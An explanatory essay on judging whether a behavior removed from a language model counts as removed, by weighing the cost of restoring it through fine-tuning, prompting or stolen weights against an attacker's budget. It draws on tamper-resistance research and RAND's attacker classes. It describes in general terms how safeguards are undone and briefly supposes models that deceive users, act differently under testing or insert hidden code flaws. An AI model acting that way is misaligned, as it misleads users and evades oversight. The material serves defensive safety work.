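# Judging removed behaviors in language models by restoration cost and attacker budget

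## What removing a behavior from a language model means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers often want a model to stop doing something, such as writing fraudulent emails or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. They can train the behavior out in several ways, and for most users it is then gone. But people with deeper access to the model, or with more money and skill, can often bring it back. One line of safety research therefore holds that whether a behavior counts as removed depends on what a person can do with the model and how much that person would spend to restore it.

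### Training a behavior in and out

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. Training sets the weights through many small updates. For each update, the training program measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights to make that error less likely. Researchers call each update a step and measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

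Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and acquires most of its grammar, facts and skills in the process. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and those models are small by commercial standards. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data, and costs a tiny fraction as much. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, and an attacker can use it to undo their work.

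Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually through example answers and human ratings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues described it as the main industry practice against misuse. Unlearning also changes an already trained model, but it aims to make the model lose a particular piece of knowledge or skill. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer leaves material on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues built two filters to keep text on potentially dangerous biology away from the model, and the stricter one removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

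### Unwilling or unable

A model may fail to help because it is disposed to refuse, even though the knowledge remains in its weights. Refusal training works on this disposition. A model may also lack the capability to help, in which case it may still answer but get the answer wrong. Data filtering works on this capability.

Restoring a disposition usually takes less work than restoring a capability. The model already has the knowledge it needs to answer well, so further training only has to change how it responds to a class of requests. To restore a capability, someone has to find or write text that teaches the missing knowledge, which may be scarce or take an expert to recognize, and then pay for enough training steps for the model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues reported a gap of this kind. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer undid earlier safeguards, while their filtered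 models resisted up to 10,000 steps. They also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering had removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to understand text about it.

Unlearning is harder to classify because it aims to remove the capability itself, but Qi and colleagues found that unlearning methods often leave the information in the weights in an easily recoverable form. A model that has "unlearned" a subject may therefore be closer to one trained to refuse questions about it.

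Deleting a model's knowledge of a task does not guarantee that restoring it will take much training, because the model may still have everything it needs to learn the task again. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one training step. In their example, the input $x$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$, where $a$ is its only weight for the task. At release $a = 0$, so the model outputs zero for either input, and nobody could recover the right answer from that output. The error is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model then answers both inputs correctly.

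The same researchers dispute this interpretation of the *Deep Ignorance* result. In their runs, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after preparation that took little compute and left the filtered model's outputs unchanged. Those runs lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original experiments, so they do not establish how filtered and unfiltered models compare under longer training. They are still a good reason to measure restoration cost directly instead of inferring it from how thoroughly the information was removed.

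### The wrapper finding of 2023

Researchers suspected before these experiments that training after pretraining hides behaviors without deleting them. The best-known early evidence comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which studied what fine-tuning does to an ability that a model already has. The researchers needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they built small ones. Some had a program for counting letters compiled directly into their weights, and others learned to count symbols in strings from an artificial grammar. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count a different symbol, using updates between ten and a thousand times smaller than in pretraining, as is common.

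A fine-tuned model could seem from its answers to have lost the old skill, but the skill was mostly intact inside the model. A simple classifier could still recover the old count from the model's internal activity. A small change laid over the original ability masked it. Jain and colleagues called this change a "wrapper", and in some cases it was confined to 5 to 15 neurons. In some settings, the old skill did fade when the updates were larger.

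A second experiment, closer to ordinary language, used small models that wrote children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned six of them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The removal barely worked in four of the six models, which still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the retraining. The other two are more informative because they started the retraining at 12%, the same rate as the comparison model. After 300 steps, they wrote twists in 69% and 81% of their stories, against 44% for the comparison model, which took 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

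That is a head start of very roughly ten to one, measured in toy models using another language model to classify twists, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a commercial system. The experiment did influence how people thought about the problem, and O'Brien and colleagues put the wrapper passage at the start of their own paper two years later. It also set a pattern for later measurements, in which researchers bring the behavior back, count the steps this takes, and compare the count with that of a model that never had the behavior.

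### Three access levels and one price

How cheaply someone can restore a behavior depends first on their access level, meaning what they can do with the model.

At the lowest level of access, a person can only send prompts. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and can add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers combining measures during training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

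At the middle level, a customer can fine-tune the model through a hosted service. The customer uploads training examples and pays for the training, often by the token, but never gets access to the weights. The developer runs the training, so it can inspect the data, refuse to train on it or close the account.

People with the highest level of access hold the weights and can change them, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that its developer cannot recall. Whoever runs the file can switch off any filters around the model. That leaves only safeguards inside the weights, which the holder can try to remove with further training.

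Restoration cost is the least money, time, skill, data and computing power needed to bring a removed behavior back to a stated level. It normally falls as access deepens, because someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune and prompt the model, though they have to supply the hardware. The attacker budget is what a stated kind of adversary can and will spend. A behavior is removed, in the relative sense, when restoration cost exceeds the attacker budget by a stated margin at a stated access level. It is merely suppressed when it is absent from ordinary outputs but takes few resources to bring back. Makers of safes have long made claims of this form. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

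Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has trained a model to stop writing phishing emails and wants to guard against a small-time fraudster who would spend up to $1,000 to restore the behavior. The developer wants a threefold margin, so restoration has to cost more than $3,000. It counts the behavior as restored once the model writes a usable phishing email in nine attempts out of ten.

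| Access level | Cheapest restoration that testers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | $20,000, mostly expert time | Removed |
| Hosted fine-tuning | $1,500, mostly effort spent on the provider's checks | Above the budget but inside the margin, so not shown to be removed |
| Open weights | $50 of rented computing | Suppressed |

The weights at release are identical in all three rows. A developer who says only that the behavior "has been removed" is right about the first row but badly wrong about the last. The first verdict would also change if an organized group with $10,000 to spend replaced the fraudster. The same margin would then require a restoration cost above $30,000, and the model would fail at every level.

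### Where the cost-based view came from

The idea of making a harmful use difficult, instead of promising to prevent it, reached language models through work on task blocking, a term from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). They assumed that a model's weights would eventually leak or be public. They proposed training the model so that adapting it to a harmful task would take as much effort as building a model for that task from nothing, and an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than use it.

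They defined the cost in two ways. Where data is scarce, the measure is how much better the released model performs than a randomly initialized one after both have trained on the same few examples. Where data is plentiful, it is the computing saved:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

Here $C$ is the compute needed to reach performance $p$ on the harmful task, $\theta$ is the released weights, and $\theta^{r}$ is random weights. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of adaptation methods the adversary can try, and in the data version of the measure its size loosely represents the adversary's resources. If the result is zero or less, the released model saves the adversary no compute. The formula also implies that no defense of this kind can make the harmful task take more compute than starting from scratch, because the adversary always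 has that option.

In a modest demonstration, Henderson and colleagues tried to block a very small language model from guessing a person's gender from a professional biography while keeping its ability to identify the profession. They then gave a simulated adversary 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings. The blocked model guessed gender about as well as a random model and kept its skill at identifying professions. They tested only the data measure and left the computing measure for later.

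Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, turned the idea into conditions that a defense should meet. The central one is resistance. A defender first picks a harmfulness score and the highest value $\phi$ it will accept. Resistance is strong if the score stays at or below $\phi$ however long the attacker trains, and weak if exceeding $\phi$ takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Stability requires that the model remain about as good at harmless tasks as before. Generalization requires that the defense also work against harmful data that the defender never saw. An optional condition, trainability, requires that honest users still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, since otherwise they would have their own reasons to remove the defense.

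Weak resistance is close to the relative sense of removal, but it measures restoration cost only in training steps. The framework assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train a model from scratch, and it covers only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It distinguishes an attacker who has the full weights from one who pays for a fine-tuning service, two of the three access levels above.

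*Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a forum post from the same research program, credited the work on self-destructing models with introducing the researchers to the subject. The post set the goal of making harmful training "impossible, hard, or expensive" and listed how to quantify the expense as an open problem. In 2024 a reader asked, "What attack budget are you imagining defending against?" The reader pointed out that the published tests were tiny, and that hobbyists unlocking a chatbot and a state building weapons would involve very different budgets. The researchers conceded that they had no particular budget in mind and that such defenses would not affect a group able to train its own model, but raising the price for everyone with less money than that still seemed worthwhile to them.

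Papers on later defenses are more explicit about how much training restores a behavior or about the attacker's limits. *DETER* (2026) presents a method that suppresses an ability during pretraining. It reports how many tokens of medical text a treated model needs to match an untreated model on such text, as a multiple of what a filtered model needs. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the fine-tuning settings and has a limited training budget.

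## Why removal is judged against an attacker's means, and the objections

With enough examples and computing power, anyone who holds a model's weights can teach it almost any behavior, including one it never had. An absolute test, which counts a behavior as removed only if nobody could ever bring it back, would therefore fail nearly every model with public weights. It would give the same result whether a hobbyist could restore the behavior for $50 or a well-funded laboratory would need a year to do it.

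Somebody still has to decide whether to publish each of those models, and because restoration cost can take any value, that yes-or-no decision needs a threshold. The useful threshold is the amount that the relevant people can and will spend, given the access they have, because harm becomes possible when a person who wants the behavior can afford to restore it. A cost of $20,000 stops a fraudster who would spend $1,000 but barely slows an intelligence service. A developer could instead choose a round number or the best result that current defenses achieve, but neither has any connection to harm.

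The argument is weaker for people who can only send prompts. They cannot train the model, so a behavior might in principle be permanently out of their reach. But testers can only report that the attacks they tried failed, and the number they can try depends on their time and money.

Researchers who build defenses already have to choose an attacker budget to defend against. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning for a chosen number of steps and trains the model to withstand it. With 50 simulated steps the defense was not robust. It improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and after that the gains shrank, possibly because the simulated and real attacks used different data and diverged more as the simulation got longer. The basic version took 2.25 hours to train, compared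 with one hour for ordinary fine-tuning. This is one method under one kind of attack, but none of its settings eliminated the behavior entirely.

### Erasing storage media

Organizations that dispose of old drives have a similar problem, because deleted files can stay on the disk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (second revision, 2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a drive counts as sanitized therefore depends on how much effort the attacker is assumed to make.

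Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set out three methods in the July draft of their revision; the final version replaced that draft in September. *Clearing* a device protects its data against simple recovery through the interface that an ordinary user has. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable. *Destroying* it protects against the same techniques as purging and differs only in leaving the device unable to store data. The draft assumes that a party such as a nation-state has access to laboratory techniques.

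Clearing a drive is similar to removing a behavior so that people who can only send prompts can't bring it back. It protects the data from someone who uses the normal interface, but not necessarily from someone who opens the case. The draft bases the choice of method on how sensitive the data is and whether the device will leave the organization's control. The owner of moderately sensitive data may settle for clearing and accept that a person "with the time, knowledge, and skills" could retrieve some of it.

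The guidance also distinguishes the effort spent erasing data from the effort needed to recover it. Technicians used to overwrite hard drives in as many as 39 passes, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. They also separate checking that a technique ran correctly from judging whether the data are out of reach. A degausser, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, can run perfectly on a solid-state drive but is unlikely to erase anything. Likewise, the time a developer spent training a model to refuse doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to restore the behavior.

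One approved technique, cryptographic erasure, leaves all the data in place. The device encrypts everything it stores, and the owner later erases only the key. Reading the data would then mean breaking the encryption, so the draft classifies this as a way to purge. If a backup copy of the key survives, the protection may be worthless.

The comparison with language models fails in a few places. Once a drive holding the only copy of a file is properly purged, nobody can rebuild the file, but an attacker can train a removed behavior back into a model using material from elsewhere. Destruction has no equivalent for a model that the developer wants people to use. The effort needed to undo a safeguard is not well studied, unlike the effort needed to break a standard cipher. NIST can refer readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, for the details of each kind of device, but AI developers have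 no comparable catalogue and have to measure restoration cost model by model.

### Identifying people in data

European data protection law covers "personal data", which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator or court considers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the controller (the organization responsible for the data) or by another person. They take into account factors such as the cost, the time required, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Data can therefore count as anonymous even if someone with enough money, time and technology could identify the people it describes.

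In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a random code, and only the Board could match the codes to the people who wrote them. Some of those people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argued that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as the key exists.

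The Court rejected that argument and held that coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not lift the protections and they actually prevented it from identifying the commenters, including by cross-checking other sources. If the data go to third parties who may have reasonable means of identifying the commenters, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever those parties then do with them.

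The Board still lost on the duty to inform. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that this duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the test is whether the controller can identify the person. The Board could identify the commenters, so it owed them notice whether or not their comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling in the Board's favor and sent the case back. Whether data are personal can therefore depend on who holds them, but whose viewpoint matters depends on the duty in question. By analogy, a developer might show that its customers lack the means to restore a behavior and still owe the public an account of what the original model could do.

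The relative reading is politically contested. The European Commission proposed aligning the legal definition of personal data with the judgment, according to the National Law Review. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Within weeks, a leaked compromise text from the member states had dropped the new definition, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

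The legal test is a poor model for AI safety in some respects. The Court treats a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the law prohibits it. That makes sense for Deloitte, an auditing firm with a reputation and a contract, but an attacker who wants a model to write phishing emails has already decided to break the law. Deloitte was a single, known recipient, whereas anybody can download open weights. Re-identification mostly harms the people in the data, while a restored weapons capability could harm a great many people who never dealt with the developer. A risk that a court could call insignificant in a privacy case may therefore be far too high for a weapons capability.

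### Removal as a fact about the model

One objection is that removing a behavior should be a fact about the model, just as whether a manufacturer has taken the lead out of a paint does not depend on who might want to put it back. The relative definition makes removal depend on people who have nothing to do with the weights. In the invented phishing example, the prompts-only verdict changed when a richer attacker replaced the fraudster, although nobody had changed the model.

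Such a critic could cite internal facts. In experiments described in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a small test model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret. A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Jain and colleagues used, still scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model. When they then trained the model directly on the secret, it came back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed", and it mentions no attacker or budget.

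The reply is that restoration cost is also a fact about the model once the access level and available technology are fixed. The load a bridge can carry does not change when a heavier truck arrives, but whether the bridge is safe for that truck does. Similarly, the relative definition separates the measurement from the verdict, and only the verdict depends on the attacker. At the two lower access levels, the measurement also covers the filters and account checks around the model, so it describes a whole service rather than the weights alone.

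Judging removal only by what remains inside the model would also misjudge risk. An encrypted drive without its key still holds all its data, yet it is safe to sell. Conversely, Rosati and colleagues proved that a model with no information about a task can still learn it quickly. Even *Probe-Geometry Alignment* bases its verdict first on how fast the secret returned, which is a measure of restoration cost, and uses the probe result as supporting evidence.

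The critic is right about some questions that don't involve an attacker, though. A scientist who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a model, for example, needs to look inside it. Internal evidence is also useful to testers. If a probe can still read a supposedly deleted secret, they should suspect that there is an easy way to restore it, even if they have not found one.

### Behaviors that return without an attacker

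Judging removal by an attacker's budget assumes that someone wants the behavior back. That assumption fits phishing emails and dangerous biology. It fits badly when a developer has trained a model not to deceive its users, because the worry is that the model will still deceive them in some situation the training did not cover, without anyone intending it or paying for it. Even if the developer showed that retraining the model to deceive would cost a million dollars, that figure would be almost no evidence of how often the model deceives people now.

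The definition already answers part of this objection. Restoration cost is the price of the cheapest way to bring the behavior back, which may be something a user does by accident. If $20 of harmless fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts makes a model deceptive, the restoration cost is at most $20, because an attacker could do the same thing on purpose. The removal then fails against almost any attacker's budget. A careful measurement should therefore include ordinary uses of the model as well as hostile ones.

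A behavior that an attacker can restore with little training may still not return by itself. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* also reports fine-tuning the edited model on background text about the same subject that left out the secret. Over 50 steps, the probability of the model producing the secret stayed below 0.0026, whereas a single step of training on the secret was enough to recover it. The experiment does separate deliberate restoration from spontaneous return, but 50 steps is short, and a memorized secret in a small test model is very different from deception in a commercial one.

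The rest of the objection stands. An unwanted disposition should be judged by how often it appears across the situations the model will meet, and restoration cost does not measure that. If a model deceives its user in one conversation in a million, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about ten deceptive ones daily, however high the restoration cost. Testers would have to estimate the rate under realistic conditions, including long conversations and harmless fine-tuning, and consider whether the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

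### Developers who name weak attackers

Unlike an absolute test, a test based on the attacker's budget has a number the developer can adjust. The developer usually picks the attacker, and it loses money if the model fails. In the phishing example, restoring the behavior through hosted fine-tuning cost $1,500, short of the required $3,000. The developer could spend months improving its checks, or it could decide that the realistic attacker is a teenager with $400. That would lower the required cost to $1,200, and the same model would pass.

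Omitting the budget, however, would not stop developers from assuming a weak attacker. A developer who says a behavior is gone because the model refused in ordinary testing has assumed an attacker who types a plain request and gives up. This attacker is weaker than the teenager, and the developer has left the assumption unstated. If the budget is stated, an outsider can at least object that $400 is absurdly low.

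Practice in the other two fields suggests ways to limit the abuse. Under the NIST draft, an organization classifies its data by sensitivity early in a system's life, reviews the classification at least every three years, and chooses an erasure method to match. It therefore records the data's sensitivity before anyone knows what erasing a particular drive will cost. A developer could similarly commit to an attacker budget, based on the harm the behavior could do, before its testers measure restoration cost.

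On data law, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, reads the judgment as putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that data are anonymous. She also criticizes the Court for considering only the recipient that the controller expected. She prefers the "motivated intruder" test of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which is based on a hypothetical attacker who sets out to identify a person. As she reads it, the test covers every attacker relevant to the situation, including people who were never supposed to get the data, and its result depends on whether the data are published to everyone or shared with one firm. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives weights to one trusted partner should consider who might steal them from that partner.

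A developer can understate the range of attacks as well as the size of the budget. Rosati and colleagues call a guarantee "attack-relative" when it covers a single attack, and "robust" when it must hold for every attack in a stated family. A developer could name an attacker with a large budget but test only one clumsy method, and the result would look impressive while showing very little. None of these rules removes the incentive to understate. The NIST draft lets an owner accept a risk, but an AI developer's risks fall largely on other people, which is a strong reason to have someone else set or at least review the budget.

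### The word "removed"

Most people who read that a company has removed a dangerous behavior will think it is gone. Few will look for a definition under which "removed" means "too expensive for a fraudster with $1,000 to restore". A school choosing a tutoring program, or a legislator deciding whether to regulate open weights, might act differently if they knew the price of restoring the behavior. A technical definition does not excuse a writer who knows that most readers will misunderstand the claim.

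This objection is correct about the word "removed", and a defender of the relative standard should concede it. IAPP reports that the EDPB and EDPS raised a related complaint in their opinion, arguing that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". A developer should similarly state the restoration cost, for whom and with what access, in the public claim and not in a footnote. Specialists can still use "removed" as shorthand among themselves.

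Despite this objection, restoration cost is still a reasonable measure, because the alternatives would inform the public no better. If developers could say "removed" only when restoration was impossible, they would have to describe behaviors in nearly all open-weight models as "not removed", and readers could not tell which were easy to restore and which were hard.

### Where the standard applies

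The relative standard suits claims about misuse when an identifiable kind of person wants the behavior, testers can make a serious attempt to restore it, and lack of money, skill or access would stop that person. For example, other people can check the claim that "a lone fraudster cannot get usable phishing emails from this service for less than $3,000." The standard is also useful for comparing two safeguards, or the same model at two access levels.

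Judging removal by restoration cost is of little use against an adversary with practically unlimited means, such as a major state that can train its own models. A published model will fail any test that assumes that budget, so the saving that Henderson and colleagues defined is a more useful measure. Claims about what a model contains, such as whether a memorized document is still in the weights, require tests of the model's internals, with restoration cost as supporting evidence at most. If the claim is about how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, evaluators need to measure how often the behavior occurs under realistic conditions.

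Some behaviors need more than one test. For example, a developer may train a coding model never to insert hidden flaws into software. A criminal might pay to restore that behavior, and the model might also insert flaws unprompted in a situation that nobody tested. The developer needs to measure the restoration cost to assess the first risk and the failure rate to assess the second, because a good result on one test doesn't rule out the other risk.

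## Choosing the attacker budget for each access level

The phishing example used the same fraudster with $1,000 at every access level to keep the arithmetic short. But different people can reach a model at different levels, so a developer needs a separate budget for each level and a reason for each budget.

Like restoration cost, an attacker budget covers more than money, so a dollar figure alone can be misleading. A graduate student in machine learning may need only $50 of rented computing to do something that a wealthy amateur couldn't do without hiring someone with the student's skills.

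### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defined five "operational capacity" classes to quantify the capacity of potential attackers on AI companies. Their 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is about preventing theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions. Each class covers single operations up to roughly the strength shown here.

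| Class | People and time | Money | What they start with | Who RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organization | Many hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack without choosing a target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Many individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
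| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
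| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes have widely spaced budgets. If testers find that restoring a behavior costs $50,000, the developer can claim that this is beyond OC2 and within reach of OC3, but OC3's budget limit is a hundred times OC2's, and many real groups probably fall between the two. Some attackers can also mount higher-class operations more often than one might expect. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

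Most of each definition describes the attacker and would apply to any target. RAND has already reused the classes once, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned from stolen weights to stolen "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They kept all five classes and changed the list of attack routes and the protective measures. A developer can likewise reuse the headcounts, durations and sums of money for restoration.

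The skills need replacing, though, because an expert at breaking into networks may never have trained a model. Restoration requires expertise in machine learning and often in the subject of the removed behavior, since someone has to recognize whether the restored model's answers are any good. A person fine-tuning a downloaded model has little use for legal cover or intercepted communications, but does need computing power and suitable training data, which the RAND definitions don't mention.

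Theft also uses up money, so the same attacker can have different restoration budgets at different access levels. Suppose an OC4 group has $10 million and spends $8 million stealing a model's weights. It has $2 million left to restore whatever the developer removed. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the group can spend the full $10 million on restoration. A cautious developer might still assume the full $10 million for stolen weights, since nobody knows in advance what the theft will cost, and a thief could pass the weights to someone who paid nothing for them.

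RAND provides a scale of attacker classes but leaves each company to choose which class to plan for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional, meaning that it describes the protection a particular asset would probably need against a particular class of attacker.

### Budgets in AI research

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give an example argument that a hosted assistant adds little risk of misuse. They assume the attacker is a "novice", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, which excludes people who are merely curious.

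This novice doesn't fit anywhere on RAND's scale, because they may have three times as much money as an OC2 professional but less skill than an OC1 amateur. Money can make up for the missing skill. A novice who could never find a jailbreak alone (an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse) could still buy one if it sold for $500. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having their hypothetical developer watch the black market for jailbreaks and buy any that sell for less than a novice might conceivably spend.

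OpenAI had a much stronger attacker in mind when it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a team that has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect data on the harmful subject, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team also has a computing budget of, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", which means $1 million to just under $10 million for time on the chips used in training. Salaries and data would be extra.

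The reader who asked in the 2024 forum discussion which attack budget the researchers had in mind also gave rougher estimates, without explaining how they were derived. For the open-source community unlocking a chatbot, the reader suggested at least $1 million, "maybe much more". For China or a large terrorist group, the reader suggested 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch.

A million dollars can be a reasonable budget for the hobbyists the reader described, even though RAND's amateurs have $1,000, because a community can divide the work and share the result. As Wallace and colleagues point out, people have already published versions of many open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads one pays almost nothing, however much the restoration cost. The budget for open weights should therefore be that of the best-resourced group that might restore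 the behavior and publish the result, not that of the eventual user.

The percentage estimate has a different problem, because training cost can mean several things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two figures for DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. One to ten percent of the smaller figure is $56,000 to $560,000, which would give China a smaller budget than the hobbyists. The same percentages of the larger figure come to at least $5 million to $50 million. It is also unclear why a state's spending should depend on the developer's costs rather than on how badly the state wants the behavior.

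RAND and the forum reader also disagree about terrorist groups. RAND puts well-resourced ones in its $1 million class, while the reader grouped large ones with China. Their budgets would match for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only at the bottom of the reader's range.

The seven-figure budget for OpenAI's team is 33 to more than 300 times the novice's $30,000. Much of that gap comes from access. Clymer and colleagues considered only a service that the developer controls and excluded open-weight models, while Wallace and colleagues were planning for weights that OpenAI could never recall.

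### From a kind of attacker to a number

A developer can start by estimating what the behavior is worth to the person who wants it. A fraudster who expects to earn $5,000 from a restored model has little reason to spend more than that on restoring it. A terrorist group isn't looking for a profit, so its budget is limited by how much money it can raise.

The number of possible attackers matters, as well as the typical attacker's budget. Clymer and colleagues used a "willingness to pay" distribution of how much time different novices would spend on an attempt. Such a distribution can also be measured in dollars. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people a year would spend at least $100 to restore a certain behavior. Of these, 500 would spend at least $1,000, 20 would spend at least $10,000, and one would spend at least $100,000. Suppose also that one in 20 people who succeed goes on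 to do serious harm. A restoration cost of $1,000 would then leave about 25 serious harms a year, and a cost of $10,000 would leave about one. A developer that could accept one serious harm a year would set the budget at $10,000.

This result depends heavily on the severity of the harm. If the behavior could help someone kill thousands of people, the developer might accept one such event in a thousand years. With the same one-in-20 chance, it could then tolerate only one successful attacker every 50 years. That attacker would be richer or more determined than anyone in the invented list, and there is almost no real data on such people. Budgets for catastrophic behaviors therefore depend mostly on judgment about rare attackers, and a developer should explain that judgment instead of presenting the number as a measurement.

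Anthropic used similar reasoning to narrow the attackers it planned for. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a May 2025 revision that removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's control, from the scope of the security standard then in force. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk at that level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on any request than through theft, and said the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the overall risk much.

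Deeper access should normally have at least as large a budget as shallower access. Anyone who could open an account can also download a published file, so the open-weights budget has to cover those people and better-equipped groups. Hosted fine-tuning can be an exception if the provider vets its customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists fine-tuning access among the conditions that can vary with how much OpenAI trusts a user.

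One reason to leave a rich attacker out of the prompts-only budget is that it usually has better options. A team with $5 million can open an account too, but it can also hire experts or fine-tune someone else's open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider is watching. If the behavior is available nowhere else, this reason no longer applies, and the budget should include the rich team at every access level.

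### Replacement cost as a ceiling

Replacement cost is what an attacker would pay to get the same behavior without this model. Once restoration costs more than that, a well-informed attacker goes elsewhere, and further resistance protects nobody from them. The most resistance worth building against a given attacker is

$$T = \min(mB,\; R)$$

Here $B$ is the attacker budget, $m$ is the margin that the developer wants, and $R$ is the replacement cost.

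In the phishing example, restoration had to cost more than $3,000. If the fraudster could instead restore the same behavior in a rival's open-weight model for $50, raising the first model's restoration cost from $100 to $3,000 would make no difference to the people who receive the emails. The behavior would still count as suppressed at $100, however, because replacement cost affects only whether more resistance is worth paying for.

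The cost of training a model from scratch is an upper limit on replacement cost, as Henderson and colleagues recognized in their work on task blocking, but that limit depends on who does the training. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is roughly what one more training run costs an organization that already has the chips, staff and recipe. A group with none of these would have to spend far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about stolen techniques, which are useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply them. A state with its own AI laboratory may already have a model that does what it wants, in which case its replacement cost is close to zero.

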